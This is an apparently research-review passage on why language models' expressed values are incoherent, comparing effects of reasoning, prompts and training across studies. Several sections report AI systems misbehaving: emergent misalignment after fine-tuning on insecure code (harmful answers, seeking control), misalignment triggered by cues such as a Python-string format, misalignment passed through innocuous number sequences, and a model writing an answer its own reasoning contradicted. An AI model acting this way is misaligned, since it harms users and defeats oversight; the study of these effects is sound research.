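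*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classifies models' moral justifications by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, and finds that the stage does not determine the action. This is only weak evidence that the arguments have no effect, because all the justifications plotted fell into the two highest stages, which leaves little variation to study, and because people can use equally sophisticated principles to defend opposite actions.

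### Following a value from statement to advice

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tracks values through a whole response. Its test, VALDI, contains 4,941 requests for advice, which GPT-4o rewrote from 1,194 original scenarios, and uses ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, benevolence and power.

For each scenario, a model performs three tasks. It first states whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each value. It then gives advice without writing any reasoning first. Finally, it writes four steps of reasoning before giving advice. Two OpenAI models identify the values in each text and label its stance on them.

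Two of the five measures compare the stated values with the advice. The alignment rate is a score from 0 to 1 that balances accuracy across the three stances, and the alignment distance measures how far apart the stances are. The other three compare the reasoning with the advice that follows it. Survival is the share of values in the reasoning that also appear in the advice, and suppression is the share that do not. Emergence is how often a value missing from the reasoning appears in the advice.

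In three of four models, the alignment rate was lower after reasoning:

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

These results come from 500 scenarios, and permutation tests suggest that none of the differences is due to chance alone. Rakshit and colleagues call reasoning "pseudo-deliberation" when it looks principled but does not align the advice with the stated values.

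The differences are small, however. If each stance is −1, 0 or +1, the distance between the stated values v and the advice a is

distance = (1/20) × the sum over the ten values of |v − a|.

Across all 4,941 scenarios, GPT-4o's distance rose from 0.1685 without reasoning to 0.1785 with it. Multiplying the difference by 20 gives 0.2, the equivalent of one extra value moving from "encourage" to "neutral" in every five scenarios.

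Such a change may not be a contradiction, because when VALDI compares advice with stated values, it counts a value that the advice never mentions as neutral. A model that says it would encourage seven values but gives advice about only three of them therefore loses points for the other four. If reasoning makes advice more selective, the alignment rate can fall even though the advice never opposes a stated value. A better measure of incoherence would count only cases where the model encourages a value in one task and discourages it in the other.

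The suppression results have a similar problem. For GPT-4o, the published counts for all ten values add up to 19,863 mentions in the reasoning, 53% of which did not appear in the advice. Only 572 values appeared in the advice but not in the reasoning. Suppression was 83% for power and 32% for security. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that later training may favour socially acceptable values in the final answer. That is possible, but good deliberation also involves setting some considerations aside. A model that considers whether a user should seek status, and decides that status doesn't matter, need not mention it in its advice.

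Rakshit and colleagues also tried to repair the mismatch with an automated editor, which compared the values in a text with the model's stated values and rewrote the text. On 500 scenarios, up to two rewrites of GPT-4o's immediate advice raised its alignment rate from 0.451 to 0.577. Rewriting the reasoning and then generating new advice raised the rate only from 0.432 to 0.444. Doing both gave a rate of 0.521.

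This comparison favours rewriting the advice because the editor worked directly on the text that the researchers later scored, used the same method to detect values as the final evaluation, and kept a rewrite only if its score didn't fall. In a blind test, human judges did prefer the rewritten advice to the original in 65 to 68% of comparisons, excluding ties. They also preferred advice based on repaired reasoning in 57 to 60%, but they were comparing it with a different original, so the two results don't show which repair people prefer.

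The tiny gain from repairing the reasoning is more relevant to the source of the incoherence, because it suggests that changing the values in the reasoning did little to change those in the advice. But GPT-4o would not have written the repaired reasoning at that point without the editor's instructions, and Macar and colleagues found that such edits can understate the influence of reasoning. A fairer test would be to resample the model's own reasoning until it expressed the missing value.

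### How repeated moral instructions settle an answer

Models' responses can become more consistent over several rounds of correction. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told models to avoid harm or stereotypes without saying what was wrong with their previous answers. Performance usually settled after one round on multiple-choice questions, and within about six rounds on average when models rewrote toxic text.

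Liu and colleagues propose that the instructions activate a moral concept the model already has, which makes its output less uncertain. They write the probability of an answer y to an input x as

P(y given x) = the sum over concepts c of P(y given c and x) × P(c given x),

where the concept is either moral or immoral. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives a harmless answer 95% of the time under the moral concept and 40% of the time under the immoral one. If the two concepts are equally likely, 67.5% of its answers will be harmless, and two runs will disagree 44% of the time. If instructions raise the probability of the moral concept to 90%, then 89.5% of answers will be harmless and disagreement will fall to 19%. Training supplies the concepts, and the instructions change which one has more influence.

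Liu and colleagues looked for this mechanism in Zephyr-7B, a small open model, by measuring how closely its activations matched a direction associated with non-toxic text. Moral instructions moved the activations towards that direction, and uncertainty fell over successive rounds. However, each round also added moral language to the prompt, so the activations may partly reflect that language.

The settled answer also depended on the instructions staying the same. When the researchers inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activations immediately became more toxic, despite the earlier moral instructions. With immoral instructions in every round, the activations settled on the immoral concept. Repeated instructions can therefore make answers more consistent without giving the model a value that it keeps when the prompt changes. Restating a principle in its own reasoning might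 affect a model in the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

### When training and reasoning give different answers

Sometimes the final answer contradicts the reasoning. Anthropic describes a case of what it calls "answer thrashing" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which reports tests of the model. While solving a geometry problem during training, the model repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24, but kept writing 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and finally answered 48.

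Anthropic attributes this answer thrashing to an error in training. The correct answer was 24, but the answer key was wrong, so training gave a higher reward for 48. Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems with wrong answer keys. Here, its researchers traced the final answer to an internal pattern that promoted "48" and was already active while the model processed the question. This supports their explanation that the model had memorized the wrong answer, which then competed with its correct calculation.

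Training is the source of the error, but the visible contradiction probably also depends on reasoning. Training on a correct answer key would not have pushed the model to memorize 48. With reasoning turned off, the model might still have answered 48, but there would have been no written reasoning for the answer to contradict. If both are true, the contradiction comes from an interaction between training and reasoning, though Anthropic does not report either comparison.

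Answer thrashing appears to be rare. Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate at about 0.01% of that model's transcripts, roughly 70% lower than for Opus 4.6.

The example also concerns arithmetic, not values. A similar conflict could arise if training rewarded a model for recommending one product, but the model concluded in its reasoning that honesty required recommending another. Human raters often disagree about values, so training could easily reward answers that conflict with a model's stated principles. No one has tested whether this would produce the same struggle or a smoother justification for the rewarded answer.

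### Results that would locate the source

Most of these experiments examined single choices, so researchers would need to apply the same methods to contradictory ones. For a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the results could point in different directions:

| Test | Points to the weights | Points to the reasoning | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe each choice before reasoning | The predicted choices already form the cycle, and reasoning leaves it unchanged | The predicted choices follow one ranking, and the cycle appears only after reasoning | The predicted choices form the cycle, but reasoning can break it |
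| Resample the reasoning | The cycle remains whatever reasons the model writes | The cycle disappears when a particular reason happens not to appear | The cycle depends on a reason that the model almost always writes again |
| Replace moral reasoning with unrelated text of the same length | The cycle remains | Only moral reasoning produces the cycle | Moral reasoning strengthens a cycle that also appears with unrelated text |

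For results in the left-hand column, the prompt could still be part of the cause, so researchers would need to repeat the test with different wordings. A reason that keeps reappearing is consistent with both training and reasoning in use as sources of the incoherence, because training makes the model likely to write the reason, and writing it then changes the choice. Researchers can use resampling to measure how much the choice depends on that reason, but they need to compare models with different weights to find out how the model came to favour it.

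## Values traced through training

Researchers can see how training changes a model's values by asking each checkpoint the same questions. They can also train copies of one model on different data and see which data makes their values less coherent.

### Stances from one checkpoint to the next

Bhatia and colleagues followed four base models through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. The researchers took 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each checkpoint answered all 550 questions five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

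Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability on a topic, or its share v(s), over a phase of training:

M(s) = v(s) at the end − v(s) at the start.

Drift time is the fraction of training steps a stance takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. If a neutral share rose from 0.30 to 0.70 and first came within that interval of its peak after 600 of 6,000 steps, the drift magnitude would be 0.40 and the drift time would be 0.10.

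For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers compared two public datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral share by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but the supportive share by 0.15. The WildChat run lasted about 6,000 steps and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500, so 0.09 is about the shortest drift time they could have recorded, and the real change may have been faster.

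WildChat and Alpaca are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions, and the stances in their examples seem incidental. GPT-4o classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat conversations as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were closer to refusals than to balanced discussions. Much of what looks like a neutral value may therefore be a tendency to decline to answer.

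### Preference data with and without a difference in values

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two standard sets of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using three methods. PPO trains a separate model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores while penalizing it for moving far from its starting point. DPO learns directly from the pairs, without a scoring model. SimPO also learns directly from the pairs, but doesn't compare the model with its starting point.

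The researchers' conclusion that standard preference data changes values little or not at all is slightly too strong. On climate change, UltraFeedback raised the supportive share by 0.27 with SimPO and by 0.20 with PPO, which is more than Alpaca added on immigration during supervised fine-tuning. The neutral share fell in all nine tabulated cases (three methods on three topics), by 0.05 to 0.24.

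Their explanation for the mostly small changes is that the two answers in a standard pair usually express similar values. They differ more in length, tone or style. The quantity that DPO minimizes shows why this matters:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(w)/p₀(w)) − ln(p(l)/p₀(l))]).

Here w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, p is the model's current probability of writing an answer, and p₀ is its probability before this phase began. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Training reduces the loss by making w more likely relative to l. If both answers support action on climate change but w is better organized, training can reduce the loss by making the model's answers better organized, without changing what they support.

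To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They labeled the supportive answers as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in the smaller Llama model after its fine-tuning on WildChat.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
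|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Preference optimization can clearly change values when the paired responses express different values, but the effect depends heavily on the method. PPO's penalty probably explains much of its weak effect, since a smaller penalty allowed larger changes. However, some of the difference between the methods may come from the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights and was 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two methods.

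Bhatia and colleagues also argue that DPO strengthens stances a model already leans towards and moves it only partway towards others. The smaller Qwen model fits this description, since its support for immigration rose by 0.56 but its opposition by only 0.16. The Llama model fits it less well, because its opposition to abortion rose by 0.90.

The stance labels can also be misleading. When the Llama model was trained on pairs in which the preferred answer opposed racism, the share of its answers labelled as opposing racism rose by 0.15, but the share labelled as supporting it rose by 0.18. GPT-4o may have labelled support for anti-racist measures as support for racism.

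### What an average stance leaves out

These results show which values training produces, but not whether those values are coherent. As with the safety questions, a model whose answer to each question changes between runs can have the same average as one that answers each question the same way every time. There may be good reasons for the second model's answers to differ from question to question.

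A large drift can also leave consistency almost unchanged. On abortion, the Llama model's neutral share must have been at least 0.86 after supervised fine-tuning, because DPO on the supportive pairs later reduced it by that amount. After DPO on the opposing pairs, the model's opposing share was at least 0.90. Its answers went from almost uniformly neutral to almost uniformly opposed, so they were probably about as consistent as before.

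The experiment produced five answers to each question at every checkpoint, which is enough data to measure one kind of incoherence. Researchers could calculate how often two answers to the same question take different stances, and whether that rate rises or falls during training.

### Narrow training and uneven misbehaviour

Training can also change values that its data never mentions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained unrequested security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of test cases. It also gave harmful answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o never did. After the same fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers was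 about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on insecure code also did not cause it when the user had explicitly asked for insecure code.

A 20% rate is also an average. The model could give harmful answers occasionally on every question, in which case repeated runs would disagree, or every time on a fifth of them, in which case any incoherence would be between questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, so the truth is probably somewhere between these extremes.

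The type of misbehaviour also varies with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice makes them give directly harmful recommendations. None of this proves that the resulting values are incoherent, because a model with one stable set of bad values could also show them more often on some questions than on others.

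Betley and colleagues also tracked how the change develops. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on secure or insecure code, with five random seeds, and tested it every 10 steps. Both versions changed rapidly at first. After about 40 steps, the probability of misaligned choices kept rising in the models trained on insecure code, but levelled off or fell in those trained on secure code. By then the two groups had already begun to differ in the code they wrote, and their performance on that task continued to improve. Stopping early would therefore not be a reliable way to teach the narrow skill without the wider change.

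Inspecting training data would not always reveal that it could make a model misaligned. Models trained to continue number sequences became misaligned when the training examples came from a model instructed to be evil, although those examples often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that sequences from a misaligned model could pass on misalignment even after the researchers had removed such numbers. Bhatia and colleagues' method, which classifies the stances in a dataset, would find none in a list of numbers.

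### Answers that become less repeatable

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) tested whether harmful training makes models' value judgments less consistent by asking the same questions repeatedly. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, they compared the original model with one version fine-tuned on insecure code and another fine-tuned on secure code. Each version played 100 characters and, as each character, answered 30 items from a moral questionnaire ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5 and at a temperature of 0.1. The prompts asked for the rating first, so the models did not write an argument before choosing it.

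Costa and Vicente define robustness as

R = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated ratings).

Robustness fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. For a single model, the typical spread of its ratings would become four times as large with a 75% fall and 2.5 times as large with a 60% fall. Much of the instability therefore came from fine-tuning on code, whether or not the code was insecure.

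The harmful data did add a more serious instability, in which answers changed by larger amounts between runs. When the secure-code models' answers varied, most stayed within one point on the scale. When the insecure-code models' answers varied, between 49 and 74% differed by two points or more. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o could have a character almost fully endorse a moral statement in one run and almost fully reject it in another. Its ratings for the same character and question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 after training on secure code and none before fine-tuning.

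A general loss of ability does not seem to explain this. None of the models showed a statistically detectable loss on a general knowledge test after training on insecure code, and all three versions of GPT-4o made no mistakes on 300 simple lookups that used the same scale. The pattern also appeared after training on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In two Qwen models, robustness fell by 38 to 47% after training on harmful advice and by 26% after training on good medical advice.

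Because the models were playing characters, their ratings may be weaker evidence of the values they express by default. The percentages also look large partly because the original models' ratings hardly varied at such a low temperature. Still, the result is direct evidence that changing the weights can make value judgments less repeatable without any change in how the model reasons. Costa and Vicente attribute the loss of repeatability to damage to the model's ability to represent distinct characters, which would make training a source of incoherence even if the number of characters stayed the same.

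### Good behaviour that depends on a cue

Training can also produce a model that behaves well on ordinary prompts but badly on prompts that resemble its harmful training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

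The difference was larger when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, but it rose to 22.3% when an added instruction told the model to format its answer as a Python string. A change of format is no moral reason to change values, so this is a clear case of incoherence between wordings. Training gave the model a tendency that appeared or not depending on the prompt.

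Earlier research had suggested that insecure code must make up at least 75% of the training mixture to cause emergent misalignment. With the Python instruction, 5% was enough to cause some misalignment. The overall rate of misalignment rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. An average over questions can hide these reversals, just as an average stance can hide reversals.

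Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair models that had learned only from insecure code. They trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models then behaved well on standard tests but could still misbehave on prompts that resembled coding tasks. The repair improved their behaviour but may have made their values less coherent, because it worked in one context but not the other.

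Another repair, called inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training prompts saying that the bad behaviour is acceptable or wanted. The aim is to keep the model from concluding that it is generally malicious. This prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts, but misalignment appeared when later prompts included the added statement, an innocent statement of a similar form, or even a statement with the opposite meaning. Misalignment was less common when models learned from their own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, but it did not disappear.

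None of these repairs rewarded the model for being consistent. A developer could ask the same question in several wordings and reward the model when its answers agree. This would target contradictions more directly than adding good examples does. But a model could earn the reward by never taking a position, or by giving the same harmful answer every time, so the developer would also need to reward good answers.

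Character training would go further by rewarding answers that fit one description of the assistant across many situations. Under the persona selection model, this would strengthen one character rather than correct separate answers. The cue experiments suggest that a character trained mainly in ordinary conversation might still fail to appear when prompts resemble other training data, so researchers would need to test it on those prompts too.

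### What pretraining contributes

Bhatia and colleagues studied only what happens after pretraining. Betley and colleagues provide some evidence about the earlier stage, because they fine-tuned both the base and assistant versions of the Qwen coding model. The base model responded to every question with code, so they placed each question inside a small web application that the model had to complete. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. Narrow data can therefore have broad effects without assistant training.

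The base model also gave more misaligned answers than the assistant version, but that comparison is less reliable because harmful answers written in code are hard to distinguish from code that is merely insecure. For example, a line that displays the message "join my cult" could count as either. The researchers removed many unclear cases but still advise caution about the exact rates.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activations as it read a question before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They could do this with activations from the assistant version and also with those from the pretrained model. Pretraining may therefore help determine where misbehaviour will appear. But as with the probes that predicted moral verdicts, prediction does not establish a cause. The activations represent what the question is about, and some subjects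 may give a model more opportunities to say something harmful.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds a causal test. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. The directions were present before the harmful fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no harmful fine-tuning raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

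This suggests that narrow fine-tuning can bring out a tendency the model already has rather than create a new one. That tendency may have come from pretraining, but assistant training could also create such directions before any harmful fine-tuning begins. Repeating the test on checkpoints from before and after assistant training would distinguish between these two origins. The low ladder score of GLM-4.5 Base cannot do so, because the researchers scored that model differently from the others.

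### Principles that conflict on paper

Some conflicts may begin in the instructions that developers write for training. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company's models should behave, and developers use such documents to judge which answers training should reward. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when two principles conflict, annotators and training algorithms have to choose between them. If they choose differently in similar cases, training could push a model in both directions.

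Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Doing what the user asks conflicts with what is good for the business.

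Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), as a scale for scoring the models' answers. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores on each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios.

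They then asked whether disagreement between models points to faults in the rules. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. One of the five was o3, so it also judged its own answers. All five answers failed, or were ambiguous, in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Some of these cases involved a real contradiction in the rules. For example, when a user requested risky information with a possible research use, the instruction to assume good intentions could conflict with the safety rules, so that both helping and refusing broke a rule.

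Such contradictions are also uncommon. Even among scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, at least one answer passed in about 95%. Vague rules may be a bigger problem than contradictory ones, since the judges agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while another ruled that leaving out established theories violated the requirement to be accurate.

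However, this study only compares finished models, so it cannot show that conflicts in the written rules caused the disagreement. The OpenAI models also differ in size and training. More importantly, disagreement between models does not show that any one of them is incoherent, since each might resolve the same conflict the same way every time. To test whether the conflicts cause incoherence, researchers would have to train copies of one model under the original and the corrected rules, then compare how consistently each copy handles related cases.

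### Examples that fit two rules

Even consistent examples may leave it unclear what a model should learn. Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who explain treatment options thoroughly, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient values good explanations or prefers family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of conclusion models draw.

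Each prompt contained 5 to 40 choices by one user, who always preferred the option that combined a certain value with a certain surface feature. For example, the user might choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The last question swapped the features, and the model had to predict whether the user would choose the informal assistant that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice.

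Across nine models, predictions followed the underlying value in only 30% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Giving the models more examples made almost no difference. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, while asking them to reason first lowered it to 25%. Reasoning lowered the figure in all nine models, and the drop was significant in seven. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest this happened because the written reasoning often mentioned the surface features and gave them more weight.

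A low score is not necessarily a mistake, because the examples support both rules equally well. A model that followed the surface feature every time would score zero and be perfectly coherent. But when the user's preferred value was tradition, predictions followed the value in 51% of cases, so the models did not apply one rule throughout. The models seemed able to recognize the values, since they matched options to them accurately when the researchers named the values. They had difficulty inferring the value from the user's choices.

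The benchmark puts all its examples in the prompt and never changes the model's weights, so it bears on training only by analogy. It also tests predictions about a user rather than the model's own values. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the results reflect tendencies from the models' earlier training, and they leave fine-tuning on such examples to future work. If fine-tuning worked the same way, a model trained on preference pairs in which the more ethical answer was usually also more polished could learn to favour polish. Its values would then seem to reverse whenever the less ethical answer was better written.

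## Weights, prompt and reasoning compared within one study

Most experiments on incoherence change either a model's weights or its use of reasoning, and they measure the results differently, which makes the two effects hard to compare. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang and colleagues changed the weights, the prompt and the reasoning, but kept the survey questions and scoring scales the same. Their results show how far each factor can move a model's expressed values, but show less about whether those values are consistent with one another, because most of the measures are averages.

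### Ten values from a human survey

The questions came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, economics and social life. Zhang and colleagues combined 242 of its questions with 625 descriptions of a situation, which gives about 150,000 queries for each model. They tested 106 models, 23 closed and 83 open, and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people. To score the answers, they used the ten values from Schwartz's theory:

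| Value | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Power | Status and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Personal success through competence |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
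| Tradition | Respect for cultural or religious customs |
| Conformity | Holding back from actions that upset or harm others |
| Security | Safety and stability in society and relationships |

Five language models decided by majority vote which of these values each question measures. Each answer gets a number from 0 to 1, and a model's score for a value is the average of its numbers on the questions that measure that value. When the question is how important friends are, for example, "very important" counts as 1.00, "rather important" as 0.66, "not very important" as 0.33 and "not at all important" as 0.

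All five labelling models assigned the question about friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence would have been a more natural choice. Schwartz's theory treats stimulation and conformity as conflicting values, so a model that rates friends as very important scores higher on both. The labelling models included GPT-4o and GPT-5, whose own values the study also measured.

Such labels may have affected the results. Stimulation was the top value for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Kimi K2. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews earlier research in which models favoured universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and opposed power and achievement. These studies used different questionnaires as well as different models, and a different questionnaire could change a model's profile without any change in its values.

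### An equation with three factors

Zhang and colleagues write a model's expressed values as

v = C(P, E).

Here v is the list of ten scores. P, the prior, stands for the tendencies that training left in the weights. E, the environment, is the prompt. C, cognition, is how the model gets from these two to its answer, either directly or through written reasoning. This Prior-Environment-Cognition framework is adapted from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who treated behaviour as a joint product of a person and their surroundings.

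In this form the equation is compatible with any result, because C could be any function. To estimate the separate effects, Zhang and colleagues use a simpler version:

v = v(P) + change from the prompt + change from reasoning + remainder.

The first term, v(P), is the model's scores with an empty system prompt and no reasoning. This version assumes that the effects of prompt and reasoning are additive, as did the prediction of 5% incoherence in the invented two-by-two example. Any interaction between them goes into the remainder. The equation only organizes measurements, so a good fit would not explain how a model came to have its values.

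### Pressure in the prompt

The 625 situations combine four kinds of pressure, each at five levels: economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. For each value and each kind of pressure, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve

size of shift = |χ| × p − γ × p²,

where p is the pressure on a scale from 0 to 1. The susceptibility χ measures how strongly the value responds to light pressure, and γ measures how much the response weakens as pressure grows. If χ were 0.4 and γ were 0.2, half pressure would shift the score by 0.15 and full pressure by 0.20.

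The prompts changed power, stimulation and hedonism the most and hardly changed universalism and benevolence. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six. For every value, the curve explained more of the variation than a straight line did, by 6 to 43 percentage points.

These shifts may be consistent with a single set of values, since someone who has just lost their income may reasonably care less about excitement.

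Reasoning made the models somewhat less sensitive to the situation. Zhang and colleagues summarized the 40 susceptibilities (ten values under four pressures) as the square root of the sum of their squares, which fell from 1.58 without reasoning to 1.39 with it. They call this an 8% drop, but it is 12%, which matches the factor of 0.88 they use in later calculations. Sensitivity to economic, normative and hierarchical pressure fell by 10 to 14%, while sensitivity to risk rose by 13%.

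The simple additive equation leaves out this interaction between prompt and reasoning. Resisting pressure makes a model more coherent when the pressure is social and irrelevant, but merely less responsive when the pressure is a good reason to change its answer.

### Reasoning before and after tuning

Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning on by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Across the models, the average score rose by 0.056 for hedonism and 0.047 for achievement, and fell by 0.014 for power. Neighbouring answers to a question with four options are about 0.33 apart, so a rise of 0.056 equals moving up one option on about one question in six. Individual models' scores may have changed much more, since shifts in opposite directions cancel in an average.

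Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning favours self-enhancement (the pursuit of one's own success and status) and conservation (order and custom), though the fall in power fits poorly with the claim about self-enhancement. They also argue that reasoning adds no random noise, because including it in their statistical model didn't worsen the fit for any value. But an extra variable can't worsen the fit to the data used to estimate the model, so this is evidence only if they measured the fit on other data. Even with reasoning included, their model explained an average of 60% of the variation.

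They also claim that reasoning moves instruction-tuned models more consistently than base models. To compare the models, they projected each one's ten scores onto a two-dimensional map and measured its distance and direction from the human average. Reasoning changed the direction by 9.2 degrees for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is instruction-tuned, and by 17.3 degrees for the base version of Qwen3 8B.

The full results support this only weakly. The tuned version of Qwen3 8B changed direction by 15.6 degrees, almost as much as the base version. Every tuned Llama model changed direction more than any base Llama model did. The distances support the claim somewhat better, since reasoning brought 19 of 24 tuned models closer to the human average, compared with 16 of 26 base models.

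These results are more useful for comparing the effects of a stage of training and of reasoning in use, because 24 of the Qwen and Llama models appear in both versions, each with and without reasoning. Few other studies vary both factors. The table gives three models' distances from the human average on the map.

| Model | Base, no reasoning | Base, reasoning | Tuned, no reasoning | Tuned, reasoning |
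|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5.62 | 4.04 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.41 | 6.72 | 10.60 | 3.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.70 | 4.06 | 7.74 | 5.41 |

For Qwen3 8B, reasoning had a similar effect on both versions, bringing the base version 1.6 units closer to the human average and the tuned version 1.0 unit closer. For Qwen3 0.6B, reasoning moved the base version 4.3 units further away and the tuned version 6.7 units closer. Reasoning had opposite effects on the base and tuned versions in 10 of the 24 pairs.

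However, distance from the human average does not measure incoherence. A model could express unusual values consistently, or reach the human average by mixing extreme answers. It could also change its values while staying equally far from the average. The map can distort long distances because it reduces ten dimensions to two. The tables give no margins of error, so some of the ten reversals could be noise.

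### Whether tuning makes values steadier

Zhang and colleagues report that tuning moves the centre of a model's values and narrows their spread. The study plots a model's answers in different situations as points on a map, and dispersion measures how widely those points spread. A model with low dispersion expresses a similar value profile in every situation. Dispersion is one of the study's few measures of consistency.

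Tuning clearly moves the centre, but the direction varies. Without reasoning, tuning brought 11 of the 24 Qwen and Llama models closer to the human average and moved 13 further away. *Where do LLM values come from* also reports that training affects expressed values. In Olmo 3, an open model, they changed most during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

The evidence for a narrower spread is more mixed. Plots of Bloom 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B show smaller clouds of points after tuning, and the clouds become denser over successive generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama. Zhang and colleagues also describe the closed models as tightly concentrated. But in their table of leading models, the closed models have a higher average dispersion than the open ones (0.159 compared with 0.110), so by that measure they are less consistent across situations.

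Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the lower figure for open models but emphasize that these models differ more from one another, which is a separate matter from how consistent each model is. Most of the closed models resemble the same human group. This supports the claim that developers have produced similar models, but it does not show that any one of them is coherent.

Dispersion can also hide reversals, as the pooled rankings of Wasson and colleagues did, because each point on the map combines the answers to 242 questions.

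### Choosing the cheapest change that works

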